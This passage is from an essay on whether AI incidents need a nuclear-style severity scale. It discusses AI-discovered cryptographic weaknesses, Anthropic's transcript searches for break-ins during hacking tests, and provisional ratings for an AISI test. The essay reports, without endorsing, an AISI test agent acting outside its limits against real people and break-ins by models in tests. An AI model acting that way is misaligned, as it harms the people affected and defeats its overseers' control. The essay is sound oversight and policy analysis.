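In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government before making the announcement and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

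By then the public had been hearing about a problem for days:

| Date | Who | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | It has found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new standards. This is a separate discovery |
| 2 December | Three US agencies | AI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use, but there is no immediate and widespread threat |
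| 2 December | National Security Agency (NSA) | Operators of the most sensitive US networks should speed up their move to the new standards immediately |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery is new and valid. The British timetable, with 2030 as the deadline for the most important systems, does not change |
| 3 December | NIST | It remains confident in the new standards and will soon set earlier dates for retiring the old ones |
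| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They will move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 |

No level fits the discovery. Nobody is known to have used the weaknesses to hurt anyone, and no model escaped anyone's control. INES rates some discoveries, such as the turbine building whose doors would not have kept out a flood, by considering how likely the dangerous event was and what would have stopped it. To do that here, a rater would need to know which algorithms are affected, what resources an attack requires and how soon someone else might find it. Without that information, the rater could only place the discovery somewhere between 0 and 3 on the safeguards column.

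No AI law required the companies to report the weaknesses, because none covers a dangerous discovery that has not harmed anyone. An American nuclear plant that found a comparable flaw in its safety systems would have had eight hours to call its regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates they found the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot check this.

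Escalation was warranted because replacing cryptography takes years. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read once they can decrypt it. As with asteroids, the time needed to respond matters more than the damage so far. The agencies were probably right to act without a severity rating.

They were less successful with the public. The joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies named no algorithms and came two days after Anthropic's unrelated lattice results, so many people could not tell whether the two were connected. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the official wording. On the same day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw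 no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Specialists tried to work out the missing information. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main methods behind web encryption were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on one common type. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into a rushed and expensive upgrade that takes important systems down.

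A severity level might have made this worse. If experts can draw conclusions from a list of algorithms, a foreign intelligence service could also learn from a rating, since a high one would suggest that a practical attack on a common system exists. Secrecy was less of a problem in July, when Anthropic published attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

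The clearest public message came from Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, and it told most people what they needed to know without a severity number. Whitehouse told journalists that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said that people generally need not worry about their bank accounts, and that those who use reputable services and accept automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything.

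### Who should rate AI incidents?

The developer usually has the best evidence. Before its July disclosure, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, staff realised the search had missed some tests with internet access. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

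A regulator would have struggled to do that search in a few weeks. But Anthropic's first count was wrong, and it found the mistake while preparing to show its records to someone else, which is a good argument for outside review even when a company is open. A less open company can choose what to search and has an obvious interest in a low rating.

A regulator can demand records and compare companies, but a government body is not always neutral. AISI would have been rating its own test. The NSA's position is more awkward, because its work includes breaking codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret so it could use them. There is no public evidence that it did, but the possibility makes the NSA a poor choice to rate the discovery.

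The lattice results are the best example of an independent body at work. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 29 November. CIRG has 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic had given several of them its results two weeks earlier, so they could publish a judgement on the same day as the company.

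CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the current standards, and even those are far beyond practical reach. It expects that the attack will probably improve and recommends continuing the move to the new standards. The group gave no severity number, but it covered what a provisional rating should: how serious the finding is now, what could change that, and what people should do meanwhile.

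CIRG could do this because Anthropic chose to share its work. As of 4 December, academic cryptographers had largely stayed silent about the undisclosed weaknesses, and Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. An independent panel without a legal right to see evidence can rate only what companies show it.

A sensible arrangement would start from nuclear practice, in which the operator proposes a level and the regulator confirms or changes it. An independent panel would set the level instead when the government ran the test, had its own use for the discovery, or could not agree with the developer. The panel would need security clearances and a right to see the records.

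It is harder to decide which country's regulator should rate an AI incident. Under INES, each country rates its own events, which is simple because a reactor is in only one country. The Grok images had victims in many countries. The developer's home country can most easily obtain the records, but letting it set the level would leave the United States and China to rate most incidents involving leading models, and other governments might not accept their ratings. A joint panel would be fairer but slower. One compromise is for the home country to publish a provisional level within days and for a joint panel to set the final one.

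### Revising a provisional level

Provisional AI ratings will often be wrong, since a developer may find more victims, or none, after searching its records. A rating should therefore start as a minimum, with a note on what could raise it and a date for the next update. AISI could have rated its incident like this:

| Date in 2026 | Rating | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | No level yet | An agent has acted outside its limits. We have stopped the test and are checking whether it affected anyone |
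| 4 August | At least Level 2 | An agent acted against real people and organisations. We know of no harm and are assessing how close it came to causing any |
| 23 October | Level 2 or 3, final | We have assessed the remaining safeguards and explain how we counted them |

These entries are invented, but their dates are when AISI discovered the incident and published its two accounts. Giving no level on the first day does no harm, because the staff had already stopped the test without one.

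The IAEA's advice to explain the reason for each revision applies to AI too. When Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four, the fourth had happened seven months earlier, but someone who saw only the two totals might have thought the problem was growing. Raters also need a way to lower a level, for example if a court finds that a chatbot did not contribute to a death. The old rating should stay visible next to the new one.

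A deadline for the final rating is useful too, even if new evidence can reopen a case. The IAEA's six-month limit would have been long enough for the AISI test, but it might be too short for a theft of model weights, where the harm can come years later. The rater could give the theft a final level for loss of control and record any later attack as a linked incident.

### Keeping the scale from discouraging reports

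Publishing severity levels can hurt the organisations that disclose the most. AISI got the "hacking spree" headline because it published an account. A laboratory that had the same problem and kept quiet would have avoided both the headline and a severity level.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains that a reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold someone responsible for them, but rarely does both, because people hesitate to report voluntarily to an agency that may fine them. The paper suggests building a separate system for each purpose. American aviation divides reporting further, with at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

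The first safeguard for AI would be to keep ratings separate from fines and, as the IAEA recommends, from reporting duties. Penalties for not reporting should be heavy enough that staying silent is riskier than reporting.

Regulators could also publish minor cases, say Levels 0 and 1, as totals without company names. This would only partly protect companies, since there are so few frontier developers that a well-informed reader could often guess which one was involved. The public has a stronger claim to know the name at higher levels. Regulators could then include in the published rating who discovered the incident and how quickly the company reported it, so that readers could distinguish a company that came forward within a day from one that a journalist exposed.

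Regulators should also rate incidents they learn about from sources other than the companies. Otherwise the list would make careful companies look more dangerous than secretive ones. Even with good coverage, a company that runs more tests and checks its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, so ranking companies by number of incidents would mislead people, as it would for nuclear operators.

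### The case against an AI scale

INES has a physical basis that an AI severity scale lacks, because scientists can calculate how much of one radioactive substance gives people the same dose as another. No calculation shows that a sexual deepfake is as bad as a night in hospital. The test scale treats them alike because its definition of serious harm covers both, and no measurement could prove that someone who disagreed was wrong.

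The choice of thresholds can also determine an incident's rating. If Level 4 began at 10,000 victims instead of 100,000, the Grok images would reach it unless there were 300 or more images per person on average. The headline would probably be quite different even though the facts were the same. INES has arbitrary limits too, but its designers could draw on earlier national scales.

Nuclear raters can also put an upper limit on the severity of many events. The IAEA says that transporting a source used for industrial radiography could never cause an event above Level 4, because the source contains a limited amount of radioactive material. A general-purpose model has no known limit of this kind. The same model can write a poem or help someone break into a bank, and its developer may still be finding out what else it can do, so the "worst likely harm" in the safeguards column is partly a guess.

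The most practical objection is that the four cases called for different information or action. The organisations the hackers attacked needed to know how the hackers got in. People in the Grok images needed the images removed, laboratories needed to check their test environments, and owners of computer systems needed a date for replacing their encryption. A severity level would not have helped with any of this, and officials who spent the first day discussing one would have had less time to meet these needs.

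Supporters of a scale can reply that most readers were in none of these groups and just wanted to know how worried to be. They had to judge from words such as "spree", "serious" and "broken", which different people chose for different reasons. INES gives journalists a rating to check headlines about nuclear events against, although it has not stopped exaggerated ones. That benefit depends on raters giving the same incident the same level, and raters using the AI scales tested so far have not done so reliably. Before publishing any ratings, a regulator could give several independent teams the same confidential records and see how often their ratings agree.
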